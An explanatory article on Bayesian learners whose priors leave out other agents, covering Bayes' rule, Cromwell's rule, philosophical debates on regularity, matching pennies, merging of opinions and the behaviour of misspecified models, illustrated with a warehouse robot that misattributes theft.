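# Dogmatic priors that rule out other agents, and why evidence does not correct them

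## What is a dogmatic prior, and why can evidence not move it?

A dogmatic prior is a set of starting beliefs that assigns zero probability to something that could be true, or so little that the evidence the learner will see cannot raise it. In Bayesian statistics, a learner, which may be a person or a computer program, expresses its uncertainty as probabilities and updates them with a fixed formula, Bayes' rule, as evidence comes in. The formula only shifts probability among the possibilities the learner started with, and cannot add new ones.

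Other agents are the hardest possibilities for a learner to include, and they tend to be missing from its list. A crude model of a coin or the weather is often good enough, but a person, a rival firm or another learning program makes choices, may change its behaviour in response to the learner, and may be as complicated as the learner itself. Research on this problem draws on statistics, game theory and the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from rewards.

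### Bayes' rule

The prior is the probabilities that a learner gives to its hypotheses before it sees a given piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probabilities it gives them afterwards. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true. The hypothesis class is the set of possibilities to which the learner gives any weight. The posterior from one piece of evidence serves as the prior for the next, so "before" need not mean earlier in time, as the physicist Jaynes (1995) stresses in *Elementary Hypothesis Testing*.

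For a hypothesis H and evidence E, Bayes' rule is

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

where P(H) is the prior probability of H, P(E | H) is its likelihood and P(H | E) is its posterior probability. To get P(E), the learner multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and adds up the products. When only two hypotheses, H and K, are in play, it is easier to work with odds, because P(E) cancels:

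P(H | E) / P(K | E) = [P(H) / P(K)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | K)]

The posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under H than under K.

Both versions multiply by the prior. If P(H) is zero, the numerator is therefore zero however well H fits the evidence, and so is the posterior (provided P(E) is not zero). That posterior becomes the next prior, so later evidence cannot raise it either. Evidence also cannot move a prior of one, because a learner who is certain of H gives zero probability to everything incompatible with it.

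A warehouse robot finds a shelf empty ten mornings in a row. The goods disappear on any given night with probability 0.1 under the hypothesis "random loss" and 0.9 under "another agent takes the goods". If the nights are independent under each hypothesis, the probability of ten losses in a row is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion, under random loss and 0.9^10, or about 0.35, under theft. The likelihood ratio is 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, in favor of theft.

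After ten nights, a robot that began with a one-in-a-million prior for the other agent has posterior odds of about 3,500 to 1 in favour of it, a probability of roughly 0.9997. The change is quite sudden, with the robot's probability for the thief rising from 0.35 after six nights to 0.83 after seven. A robot that began with a prior of zero also does the arithmetic correctly, but it multiplies 3.5 billion by zero, so it is as sure of random loss after ten nights as it was at the start, and would be after ten thousand.

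### Evidence that fits badly and evidence that fits nowhere

A robot that has ruled out thieves can still learn from evidence, but only about the explanations it has left. Suppose it gives a prior of 99 percent to random loss, which empties the shelf one night in ten, and 1 percent to a bad mounting that drops the goods three nights in ten. Ten empty mornings favour the bad mounting by 3^10, or 59,049 to 1. The robot ends up 99.8 percent sure that the shelf is at fault, and its posterior is indistinguishable from that of a robot that has found a real fault.

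Jaynes works through a similar case with an imaginary reasoning robot that inspects a box of widgets. The robot is told that either a third of the widgets are defective (prior 1/11) or a sixth are (prior 10/11). It tests fifty and all fifty are bad. No human inspector would still believe that only a third of the box is defective, but the robot is nearly certain of it, with a doubt of about one part in 10^14. Jaynes attributes this to "dogmatic initial statements" that there are only two possibilities. He then gives the robot a third hypothesis, a broken machine that makes 99 percent defective widgets, with a prior of one in a million. The one-third hypothesis still gains probability at first, reaching odds of about ten to one after seven bad widgets, but by the eleventh the robot considers the broken machine more likely than not.

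For most problems, Jaynes preferred the gullible robot, which has no such reserve hypothesis. Its user keeps control over it, whereas a robot that became sceptical unprompted might reject a startling but true fact. The designer then has to know when scepticism will be needed. That seems reasonable for widgets, where an engineer can guess what might break, but much less so when the missing hypothesis is about an opponent the designer has never thought of.

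Bayes' rule fails in another way when the evidence has probability zero under every hypothesis in the class. Suppose all the robot's hypotheses assign probability zero to goods leaving a locked shelf, and one morning the locked shelf is empty. Then P(E) is zero, the formula gives 0/0, and there is no posterior. Textbooks define the probability of A given B as P(A and B)/P(B), provided that P(B) is positive. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek takes this gap as a reason to reject the ratio as an analysis of conditional probability. He proves that every assignment of probabilities has uncountably many "trouble spots". One kind of trouble spot is a genuine possibility that has probability zero.

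For a working system, 0/0 may be the less dangerous outcome. A program that divides zero by zero normally returns an error or a value that is plainly not a number, so somebody may look into it, whereas the robot that blames the mounting gives no sign of a problem.

### Cromwell's rule

The standard advice against such zeros takes its name from a letter. In the summer of 1650 Oliver Cromwell led an English army into Scotland, where the Scots had accepted the son of the executed Charles I as their king. On 3 August he wrote from Musselburgh to the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland. He asked whether everything its ministers said was infallibly in agreement with the Word of God, and begged them to "think it possible you may be mistaken", in the text that the Army of England published that year. (He was less troubled about his own side, which had, he assured them, "light and comfort increasing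 upon us day by day".)

The British statistician Dennis Lindley wrote in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (1980) that nothing in the usual Bayesian theory forbids a prior of zero, but that it is "unreasonably rigid" to hold out against all possible evidence. He proposed an extra axiom, which he suggested calling Cromwell's rule, that no value gets probability zero when a quantity can take only finitely many values. A coin's bias, however, can be any number between 0 and 1, so a learner that spreads its belief smoothly gives each exact value probability zero. It can still home in on the right value because ranges of values carry the probability. For continuous quantities like this, Lindley's requirement is that no range gets probability zero.

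The rule exempts logical truths, so somebody who has correctly calculated the millionth digit of pi may be certain of it. As people now usually state it, for instance in Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, the rule allows a probability of 1 only with a logical demonstration and a probability of 0 only with a logical refutation. Lindley's best-known illustration comes from his textbook *Making Decisions*, in a passage that Statistics How To's *Cromwell's rule* reproduces. He told readers to "leave a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese", even if only one in a million. Without it, a reader would not change their mind even if an army of astronauts came home with samples of the cheese.

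Lindley himself explained why the rule is hard to follow. If a scientist is certain that a string of zeros and ones comes from a fair coin, their probability for a one will still be a half after a hundred zeros in a row. A scientist who allows for an unknown bias will learn from a long run of zeros, but if the string alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, their estimate will stay at about a half forever. If they also allow each digit to depend on the one before it, they can learn the alternating pattern, but not one that repeats 011. Each wider model includes possibilities to which the previous one had given zero probability.

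Lindley suggested giving a simple model a probability near one while being ready to drop it. That is sensible, but it assumes the learner has an alternative to switch to. Cromwell's rule helps when the learner has considered a possibility and is tempted to dismiss it, but it does little when the learner never considered the possibility at all.

A learner's confidence in its own record also doesn't reveal the problem. Lindley cites a theorem by the statistician Philip Dawid, under which every Bayesian is certain of being well calibrated in the long run, meaning that events to which it gives probability 0.7 will happen 70 percent of the time. This certainty is a belief the Bayesian holds about itself, not a guarantee, and even the scientist who disregards a hundred zeros has it.

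### How a prior comes to leave out other agents

An agent is something that chooses. Its choices depend on its goals and on what it has observed, which may include the learner. A leaking roof ruins goods whether or not the robot is watching, but a thief may come only on nights when the robot is charging at the far end of the building, and may stay away for a week after someone puts up a camera. The hypothesis in the shelf example, a thief who strikes with probability 0.9 every night, is a very crude model of an agent because the thief's behavior doesn't depend on anything he observes.

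Designers rarely assign zero probability to other agents on purpose. The zero usually follows from a modelling choice made for another reason. In the simplest case, the designer lists only a few explanations, such as random loss and bad mountings, and doesn't think of other agents. Another such choice is to assume that the world is stationary, so that the same probabilities govern every round. This assumption makes learning quick and theorems tractable, but it also rules out anything that adapts. A robot could consider every possible fixed nightly rate of theft from 0 to 1 and still give zero probability to a thief who watches it and adapts to what it does.

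Limits on complexity are harder to spot. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people want), explained why in an interview with Filan (2021). A Bayesian learner has to compute with all its hypotheses, so each of them must be simpler than the learner. In effect, the learner assigns probability one to the world being computationally simple, which Kosoy calls a "dogmatic belief". The learner is too complex to be one of its own hypotheses, and so is anything that can predict it perfectly. If the learner could predict such a predictor, it would have a perfect prediction of its own behavior and could do the opposite, which would make the prediction wrong.

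Kosoy's argument is about exact models. A reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an essay that introduces Kosoy's work, questioned how often a learner needs an exact model and gave a counterexample in a comment. In it, an unknown function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which every pair is linked or the size of the largest group in which no pair is. Nobody knows a fast general way to compute either number, but one query can tell the two functions apart. Given a network of n points with every pair linked, the first function returns n and the second returns 1. Someone replied that the example was valid but that such cases are contrived. They argued that a class of models that people can write down and a machine can learn from is very unlikely to contain an exact description of the real universe.

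The reply seems right about the universe, but the objection still has some force, because a learner might recognise that it faces an adaptive opponent without being able to compute the opponent's next move. To do so, it would need a less specific hypothesis in its class, and an ordinary list of fully specified models does not include one. Theorists call a problem realizable when the true environment is in the hypothesis class, and they call a prior misspecified when it leaves the true environment out.

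### Matching pennies

Game theory studies agents who react to one another. A strategy, or policy, is a rule that specifies an agent's action, or the probability of each action, after every possible history. A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other, given the agent's beliefs about its opponents. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others.

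Matching pennies is about the smallest game in which these ideas have some bite. Two players each turn a penny to heads or tails in secret and then reveal them together. If the coins match, one player, the Matcher, wins the other's penny. If they differ, the other player, the Mismatcher, wins the Matcher's. The Matcher's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Mismatcher shows heads | Mismatcher shows tails |
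|---|---|---|
| Matcher shows heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Matcher shows tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

Suppose the Mismatcher shows heads with probability q. The Matcher's expected payoff is then q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. Heads is the best response if q is above a half, and tails is best if q is below a half. If q equals a half, every strategy does equally well. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because the losing player would do better by switching. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose at random, showing heads with probability one half, and each breaks even on average.

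Now suppose the Matcher is a Bayesian who models the opponent as a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the start. After h heads in n rounds, it assigns probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next round, by Laplace's rule of succession. The Matcher shows whichever side is more probable, and heads if the two are equally probable. An opponent who knows all this can predict each of the Matcher's moves and show the other side. In round one the sides are equally probable, so the Matcher shows heads and the opponent shows tails. Tails is now more probable, so the Matcher shows tails and the opponent shows heads, which makes the sides equally probable again. The opponent therefore alternates between tails and heads forever. The Matcher loses every round, yet it grows steadily more confident that it is playing against a fair coin and should expect to break even.

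*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses a strictly alternating coin as an example of mild misspecification. The estimate settles at a half, which misses the pattern but is a reasonable approximation when nobody controls the coin. Here an opponent chooses the same sequence of heads and tails, and the Matcher, with the same estimate, loses a penny every round. The Matcher's class has no hypothesis equivalent to "the opponent shows the opposite of whatever I am about to show", so no number of losses can raise its probability.

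## How close to zero can a probability safely go?

The Matcher fails because it assigns a probability of exactly zero to an opponent who shows the opposite of whatever the Matcher is about to show. If its designer had given that hypothesis one chance in a million, the Matcher would have thought it more likely than not after nineteen straight losses, and could have stopped playing. Other small priors take a lifetime to overcome, and some never recover even though they are not zero.

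### The arithmetic of small priors

In logarithms, Bayes' rule is addition: each observation adds the log of its likelihood ratio to the log of the odds. If the true hypothesis has prior w and a single rival holds nearly all the rest, the learner starts about ln(1/w) below even odds. The average amount that one observation adds is the KL divergence, D, between the true distribution and the rival's. To reach even odds, the learner therefore needs about

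n ≈ ln(1/w) / D

observations. For a yes-or-no observation that has probability p under the truth and q under the rival,

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

In the shelf example, p is 0.9 for the thief and q is 0.1 for random loss, so D is about 1.76. A prior of one in a million starts 13.8 below even odds, measured in natural log-odds, and takes about eight nights on average to reach them. In an unbroken run of losses, each night adds ln 9, or about 2.2, so the robot's probability for the thief passed one half on the seventh night. With a prior of 10^-30, roughly the chance that a fair coin lands heads a hundred times in a row, the probability passes one half on the thirty-second night of such a run.

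The table gives the average number of nights it takes for the thief hypothesis to reach even odds against random loss at a nightly rate of 0.10, for thieves who raise that rate to different levels.

| Prior for the thief | Loss rate 0.90 | Loss rate 0.20 | Loss rate 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 3 | 104 | 8,500 |
| 10^-6 | 8 | 311 | 25,600 |
| 10^-30 | 39 | 1,556 | 128,000 |

Lowering the prior from 10^-6 to 10^-30 makes the robot wait five times as long, while replacing the blatant thief with the subtle one makes it wait more than three thousand times as long. With the subtle thief and a prior of one in a million, the wait is 25,600 nights, or seventy years, and luck could easily shift that by ten thousand nights either way.

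The formula also gives the minimum prior the robot needs. To catch the blatant thief within a week, on average, it can start with a prior as low as about 1 in 220,000. To catch the subtle one within a year, it has to start at about 45 percent, so the evidence contributes very little.

There is a more reassuring result about forecasts. A Bayesian learner predicts with a mixture, the average of its hypotheses' predictions weighted by their probabilities. The probability M(x) that the mixture gives to a whole series of observations x is a sum with one term for each hypothesis. It is therefore at least as large as the true hypothesis's own term, w × P(x). Taking logs,

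−ln M(x) ≤ −ln P(x) + ln(1/w).

The left side is the learner's total log loss, a standard score that is higher the less probability a forecaster gave to what happened. However long the series, the learner's total exceeds that of the true hypothesis by at most ln(1/w), which is 13.8 for a prior of one in a million and 69 for 10^-30. The learner's forecasts must therefore eventually converge to those of the true hypothesis. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that this convergence requires only that the truth is in the hypothesis class, not that the world is stationary.

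The bound explains why seventy years of ignorance about the subtle thief may be tolerable, because the robot's forecasts are off by about one percentage point all that time. But the bound doesn't limit how much money the owner can lose. A thief could imitate random loss exactly for three years and then empty the whole warehouse in one night. Until that night the likelihood ratio is 1, so the robot's suspicion stays at its prior. The owner then loses everything, even though the robot's excess log loss never exceeds ln(1/w).

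A prior that is large enough at the start can also shrink too far. Each quiet night divides the odds on the 0.9 thief by nine. If no thief is about, the robot's probability for one falls from 10^-6 to around 5 × 10^-324 in about fourteen months. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic has no smaller positive number, so the program rounds the next value down to zero, and learning has made the robot dogmatic. Storing logarithms avoids the rounding, but a thief who turns up then must still steal for more than a year before the robot believes there is one. The problem is the hypothesis, which assumes that the thief is at work from the first night or never. A robot that allows one chance in a thousand of a thief starting on any given night needs only four nights of thefts to believe in one.

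### Explanations that predict the same observations

A hypothesis never gains on a more probable one that makes the same predictions, however long the robot observes. Suppose the robot assigns a prior of 10^-4 to a persistent sensor fault that reports the shelf empty nine nights in ten, and a prior of 10^-9 to a rival who takes the goods nine nights in ten. Every report has the same probability under both hypotheses, so D is zero and the odds stay at 100,000 to 1 in favor of the fault. By the fifth straight report of an empty shelf, the fault is more probable than random loss. The rival's probability rises too, but it levels off at about one in 100,000. If a rival is in fact taking the goods, the robot will forecast the sensor's reports very well but keep calling an electrician to repair the sensor.

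Statisticians call hypotheses nonidentifiable when no finite amount of data can distinguish them. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) describes someone who hears the results of a series of coin tosses and tries to work out the coin's bias and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses will eventually reveal the bias but never the denomination. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, by Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, uses a relaxed form of probability theory to construct two hypotheses that agree about every finite run of tosses but disagree about the frequency of heads in the infinite long run. A learner who starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of one half will still do so after any number of tosses.

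Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if they give it different probabilities. Suppose the owner sends a person to count the stock, and that person is right 99 times in 100 under either hypothesis. Each count that finds goods missing then favours the rival by 99 to 1. Three such counts, with independent errors, turn odds of 100,000 to 1 against the rival into nearly 10 to 1 in its favour. This is harder with agents, because a thief who wants to go unnoticed has a reason to make thefts look like a fault, and perhaps to bribe the person who counts.

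### Should every possibility get a positive probability?

Cromwell's rule is advice, but philosophers also discuss a stronger, related principle called regularity, which says that a rational agent gives probability zero only to what it considers impossible. Whether rationality requires this has been disputed since the 1950s.

The older argument for regularity comes from betting. Bruno de Finetti had called a set of betting rates coherent if no combination of bets at those rates guarantees a loss. In 1955 Abner Shimony and John Kemeny each studied a stricter test, now known as strict coherence. *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968) quotes Shimony's definition, under which a person fails the test by accepting bets on which they "can at best lose nothing" and might lose something. In *Fair bets and inductive probabilities*, Kemeny complained that philosophers had laid down the axioms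 of inductive probability without justifying them, and he looked for a justification in fair betting. For finitely many events, strict coherence and regularity are equivalent. *Strict Coherence on Many-Valued Events* credits Shimony with proving one direction and Kemeny the other.

A warehouse owner who gives theft probability zero should think it fair to insure the neighbours against theft for no premium, even though the owner could lose money and could not gain any. The zero can also be implicit. An owner who gives probability one half both to "the goods will vanish" and to "the goods will vanish and no thief will take them" has left no probability for theft, even if nobody asked about thieves. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) describes a pair of bets that would expose this owner to a loss. The owner will sell, for £5, a bet that pays £10 on the first statement, and buy,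 for £5, a bet that pays £10 on the second. If a thief takes the goods, the owner loses £10, and otherwise the owner breaks even.

The argument most relevant to learning comes from David Lewis, who wrote in 1980 that someone who starts by giving a possibility zero probability and updates by Bayes' rule "would stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence". Easwaran (2014) quotes and rejects this argument in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, along with the betting argument. Easwaran replies to the betting argument that an agent need not decide by expected value alone. Providing free theft insurance has an expected value of zero for an owner who is sure there are no thieves. But if the owner still counts theft as possible, the owner can see a way to lose and no way to win, and can decline.

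On stubbornness, Easwaran points out that some theories define conditional probability even when the evidence has probability zero, so such evidence could raise a hypothesis from zero. But if nobody could ever learn a zero-probability proposition as evidence, Easwaran sees nothing stubborn in refusing to believe it. This second argument looks weak when the proposition is about a thief. The robot may never observe the thief, only the empty shelf, which has a positive probability. If the robot finds the shelf empty on ten thousand mornings and still doesn't believe in thieves, it is being stubborn by any normal standard.

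Easwaran's argument is stronger for infinite spaces. A dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a board could hit the vertical line that divides the board in half. But that line lies inside a strip one tenth as wide as the board, inside another one hundredth as wide, and so on, so the chance of hitting it is smaller than every positive real number. More generally, at most n incompatible possibilities can each have a probability of 1/n or more, so only countably many (as many as one could number 1, 2, 3 and so on) can have any positive probability. A board has uncountably many points, so they can't all have positive probability.

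One way out is to require positive probability only for possible events that somebody can describe. A language has only countably many descriptions, as Pruss (2019) observes in *Regularity*, so a single probability function can give positive probability to every possible event the language describes. One such function gives weight 1/2 to a point in the first event, 1/4 to a point in the second, and so on. This seems to solve the problem in principle for a computer program, which can only ever write down countably many hypotheses.

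Lewis and Brian Skyrms proposed instead that probabilities could be infinitesimal. In the 1960s, Abraham Robinson constructed the hyperreal numbers, which include numbers greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. The dart's chance of hitting the line could be one of these.

Timothy Williamson replied in 2007 with the example of a fair coin tossed once a second forever. Let x be the probability that it always lands heads. By symmetry, a second fair coin that starts one second later also has probability x of always landing heads. From its second toss onwards, the first coin is tossed at the same moments as the second, so it also has probability x of landing heads on all of those tosses. To always land heads, the first coin must land heads on its first toss, which has probability 1/2, and then on all the rest. Hence x = x/2, so x must be zero, even if infinitesimal probabilities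 are allowed.

Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson's Coin-Flipping Argument*, denies that the events Williamson equates have the same structure. Easwaran accepts that the probability is zero but doubts one of the intuitions behind this conclusion, because people may feel only that neither run is likelier than the other, which is weaker than thinking them equally likely. The dispute continues. *Infinitesimal Probabilities* (Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers, 2018) develops a probability theory with infinitesimals and uses it to answer Williamson, Easwaran and others.

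The hyperreals have other difficulties. Easwaran shows that an obvious way to calculate the chance of endless heads puts it above every infinitesimal and below every positive real number, but no hyperreal lies there. Hájek had called infinitesimal probabilities "ineffable", because nobody can specify which infinitesimal a given event has. Easwaran goes further, arguing that no physical fact about an agent could make its degree of belief one infinitesimal rather than another. Pruss (2014), in *Regular probability comparisons imply the Banach–Tarski paradox*, proves that the existence of anything like regular probabilities implies that a ball can be divided into pieces that form two balls of the original size. Pruss also reports two challenges from Hájek, that some events have no probability and that a large enough space forces some probabilities to be zero. Hájek concludes in *Is Strict Coherence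 Coherent?* that strict coherence is untenable.

Easwaran makes a simpler point that matters more for a learner. A posterior is never larger than the prior divided by the probability of the evidence. An infinitesimal divided by a positive real number is still infinitesimal, so ordinary evidence leaves an infinitesimal prior infinitesimal, just as it leaves a zero prior at zero. Hyperreals may formally satisfy regularity, but they don't help Lewis's stubborn learner learn from such evidence.

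Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, argues that the cases that come up in science need only an ordinary probability measure with "enough" regularity. An endless run of heads in coin flips can have probability zero without making anyone worse off. But a thief, a competitor or an opponent in a game is an everyday possibility that leaves everyday evidence, and none of the arguments from infinite spaces justifies giving it probability zero.

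### Certain to learn the truth

Belot (2023) has a different complaint, that Bayesians cannot doubt their own eventual success. *Edenic Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride) illustrates this with a pair of games. A fair toss decides whether a coin's bias is a rational number (a fraction such as 2/3) or an irrational one. The players then watch an infinite series of tosses of that coin and guess after each toss which kind of number the bias is. They win a small prize if their guesses converge to the truth, and otherwise something very unpleasant happens to them.

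In one game, a player guesses the bias of a repeatedly flipped coin. Naming the share of heads so far wins with probability one, whatever the bias is. In the other game, the player guesses whether the bias is rational. No strategy for this is safe, because each one either has some chance of losing for every rational bias in some range or is sure to lose for a large set of irrational ones. A cautious person might well play only the first game, but a Bayesian will play both, because every prior gives probability one to winning both.

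Belot's 2013 paper considers a learner who sees a string of bits, one at a time, and has to say whether the whole infinite string will be periodic. Every finite string has both periodic and non-periodic continuations. If the learner is open-minded, in the sense that no finite amount of data settles the matter for good, someone who knows its prior can act much like an opponent, showing it bits that push its probability for "periodic" above one half, then bits that push it below, and so on forever. The learner never settles on an answer, although it gave probability zero to such a failure.

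Such failures are the norm by one mathematical standard. Suppose two players take turns extending a string of bits. A set of infinite strings is comeager, or "typical" in Belot's word, if the second player can steer the result into it whatever the first player does. The strings on which an open-minded learner fails form such a set. Belot extends the result to daily forecasts of snow, where the second player makes it snow exactly when the forecaster gives snow a probability below one half. The Mismatcher beats the Matcher in the same way. In *Pride and Probability*, Zaffora Blando (2024) shows that convergence is typical for several classes of problem, but that every sufficiently complex class contains problems for which it is not.

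Cisewski, Kadane, Seidenfeld and their co-authors reply that this standard of size is self-defeating. Someone who thinks a coin is fair is certain that the share of heads will approach one half, but the strings for which this happens form a negligible set by Belot's standard. Someone who gave probability zero to every negligible set would have to be certain that the share of heads will swing forever between values near 0 and values near 1. No finite run of tosses could change that certainty, so the standard does not seem a promising cure for dogmatism.

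Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, think that this reply misses Belot's point, because he asks only that rational people be allowed some doubt about their eventual success, not required to have it. They allow for this doubt by giving up countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of incompatible events occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. Seidenfeld's group also answered this proposal in *Deceptive Credences* (Gong et al., 2020), arguing that the resulting "modest" beliefs can converge to certainty in a false hypothesis.

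The reply does seem to rule out topology as a test of priors, but a Bayesian's certainty that it will reach the truth is still only a belief about itself, as is its certainty that it is well calibrated. Cisewski and colleagues would rather judge a prior by whether people who hold different views can settle their differences with shared evidence. If their views rule out different things, each person can adopt a weighted average of everyone's beliefs, keeping most of the weight on their own. By the ln(1/w) bound, a forecaster who gives a colleague's view a weight of 1 percent will never fall more than about 4.6 behind that colleague in total log loss, which makes averaging worthwhile if the colleague has allowed for the thief.

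### The case for leaving things out

Probabilities have to add up to one, so adding a hypothesis means reducing the weight of the others. Adding a single reserve hypothesis with a weight of one in a million raises the others' total log loss by only about a millionth of a unit, however long the learner runs.

The difficulty is that there are so many possible agents. In matching pennies, for example, an opponent might choose heads or tails by a fixed rule that depends on what both players showed in the last k rounds. There are 4^k possible recent histories and so 2^(4^k) rules. That gives 16 rules when k is 1, 65,536 when k is 2, and about 1.8 × 10^19 when k is 3. When k is 10, a learner that gives every rule the same weight w has a ln(1/w) of about 727,000, which would allow it to guess blindly for a million rounds. A learner that excludes nearly all these rules can learn to predict opponents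 who use the remaining few in far fewer rounds.

Designers can soften this by giving simpler hypotheses more weight, for example by halving a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit needed to write it down. A hundred-bit hypothesis then gets a weight of about 10^-30, and a thousand-bit hypothesis about 10^-301. In the shelf example, even the thousand-bit hypothesis would pass a probability of one half after 316 straight nights of theft, if it predicted theft as well as the simple thief hypothesis does.

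Computation is the harder constraint. For the three-round opponents, exact updating would mean adjusting 10^19 weights after every round. A program can avoid this by keeping a separate tally for each of the 64 recent histories, but only because those opponents' rules have a regular form. This shortcut doesn't generally work for opponents that plan ahead or learn, and the learner may have to run a copy of the opponent's entire decision process to make one prediction. A designer with limited memory and time has to shorten the list of hypotheses, and the obvious ones to drop are those that take the most computation, which include most of the capable agents.

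## What does a learner come to believe when the truth is not among its hypotheses?

A designer who shortens the list of hypotheses to save computation may delete the true one. The learner's forecasts eventually become accurate if the true hypothesis stays on the list. Otherwise, the learner usually becomes certain of the best remaining hypothesis, which may still be a poor one, and an opponent can cause it large losses for believing that hypothesis.

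### When the truth is on the list

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the standard result for a learner that has ruled out nothing that can really happen. Let Q be the true distribution of an endless series of observations, and let P be the learner's forecast for the whole series, the weighted average of its hypotheses. Suppose that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q, a condition called absolute continuity. Then, with probability one, P merges with Q, which means that after n observations, the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event in the rest of the series shrinks to zero as n grows.

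A grain of truth is enough to satisfy the condition. If the learner gives the true hypothesis a positive weight w, then P(A) is at least w × Q(A) for every event A, so P(A) can be zero only if Q(A) is also zero.

QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* proves the theorem by tracking Z, the probability Q assigns to the observations so far divided by the probability P assigns to them. If the data came from P, the expected next value of Z would always equal its present value. Because Z is also never negative, it must converge, and absolute continuity ensures that the limit is finite and positive when the data come from Q. Each new observation multiplies Z by the ratio of Q's forecast probability for it to P's, so once Z barely changes, the two forecasts must nearly agree.

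The theorem puts no limit on how long two learners' forecasts take to converge. QuantEcon simulated a sceptic and an optimist who watched the same coin. Before the first flip, the sceptic gave heads a probability of 1/9 and the optimist 8/9, but neither ruled out any bias between 0 and 1. After 500 flips, their forecasts for the next flip differed by only 1.4 percentage points. The theorem uses a stricter measure that includes events in the distant future, and on that measure the gap was still at least 0.3 in 86 percent of the 80 simulated runs. After 2,000 flips, it was still that large in 32 percent of them.

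Merging also concerns only forecasts, so people whose opinions merge can still disagree about explanations. A reader's comment on *Understanding the merging of opinions*, an introduction to the theorem, gives an example. Charlie flips a coin out of sight and keeps reporting heads. Alice and Bob each consider three explanations: a fair coin, a coin that always lands heads, and a fair coin whose tails Charlie doesn't report. Alice's priors are 40, 40 and 20 percent, and Bob's are 40, 20 and 40. As the reports pile up, both drop the first explanation, but Alice always thinks the trick coin is twice as likely as selective reporting, and Bob always thinks the reverse. Alice and Bob do come to agree about what Charlie will report next, so the theorem's conditions don't fail here, although the reader thought they did. They still disagree about why he reports only heads, because both remaining explanations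 predict the same reports.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* points out that when a learner acts, its forecasts converge only for the policy it actually follows, and it may stay wrong about what would have happened if it had acted differently. For example, a robot that never enters the north aisle at night can correctly forecast everything it sees and still be wrong about who is in there.

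### Weight near the truth

Even a sensible learner with a uniform prior over a coin's bias fails Blackwell and Dubins's condition, because the prior gives every exact bias probability zero. If the true bias is 0.65, the share of heads is certain to approach 0.65, but the learner gave that event probability zero. QuantEcon shows that the learner's forecasts for the entire future therefore never merge with the truth. The largest gap between the learner's probability for an event and its true probability stays at 1, although the forecast for the next flip converges to 0.65.

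A learner's short-run forecasts can become accurate while its forecast of the infinite future stays wrong. If a coin has two heads and the learner starts with a uniform prior over its bias, then after n heads in a row it gives l more heads a probability of (n + 1)/(n + l + 1). After 98 heads, that is 0.99 for one more, about 0.50 for a hundred more, and zero for heads forever. For any fixed l, the probability approaches 1 as n grows. The probability of heads forever stays at zero, but few practical decisions depend on it. Sandroni (2000), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium*, distinguishes these two kinds of accuracy and observes that positive weight on every neighbourhood of the true bias is enough for short-run accuracy.

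When a learner's prior puts weight near the truth instead of on it, the total excess log loss no longer has a fixed ceiling of ln(1/w), but it grows very slowly. For a fair coin that has landed heads exactly half the time, the total is 3.2 after a thousand flips and 6.7 after a million.

Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, summarises the usual requirements for a learner to find the truth. The prior must give some weight to every neighbourhood of the truth, however small, as measured by KL divergence, and it must not be too rich in flexible hypotheses that can fit anything. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in the 1980s that even natural-looking priors can fail when the hypotheses have infinitely many parameters.

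This is why a learner with a uniform prior over coin biases can learn a bias of 0.65 but not an opponent in matching pennies who always shows the opposite of the learner's move. The prior puts plenty of weight near 0.65. But the learner's move determines the opponent's, and if heads and tails come up equally often, no coin of fixed bias gets closer to the opponent's behavior than ln 2, or about 0.69, per round.

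### The nearest wrong hypothesis

*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that when the prior has no weight on or near the truth, the posterior concentrates, under certain conditions, on the hypotheses with the least KL divergence from the true distribution. The arithmetic is the same as for small priors. If H and K are both wrong, each observation changes the log odds of H against K by an average of D(K) − D(H), where D is a hypothesis's KL divergence from the truth. The odds therefore grow exponentially in favor of the hypothesis with the smaller divergence.

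This is how the warehouse robot came to blame a bad mounting for losses caused by a thief. The divergence from the thief's nightly rate is 1.76 for random loss and 0.79 for a bad mounting, so the odds in favour of the mounting grow by a factor of about 2.6 a night. The robot becomes certain of the mounting hypothesis, which predicts only a third of the losses it observes. Its certainty depends only on how well that hypothesis fits compared with random loss.

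The nearest hypothesis in KL divergence may not be the one a person would choose, either. Suppose the goods vanish on 5 percent of nights, and the robot's two hypotheses are 0.1 percent and 20 percent. The first is off by about 5 percentage points and the second by 15. But KL divergence heavily penalises a hypothesis that gave a very low probability to events that happen. The divergence is 0.148 for 0.1 percent and 0.094 for 20 percent, so the robot ends up certain that the rate is 20 percent.

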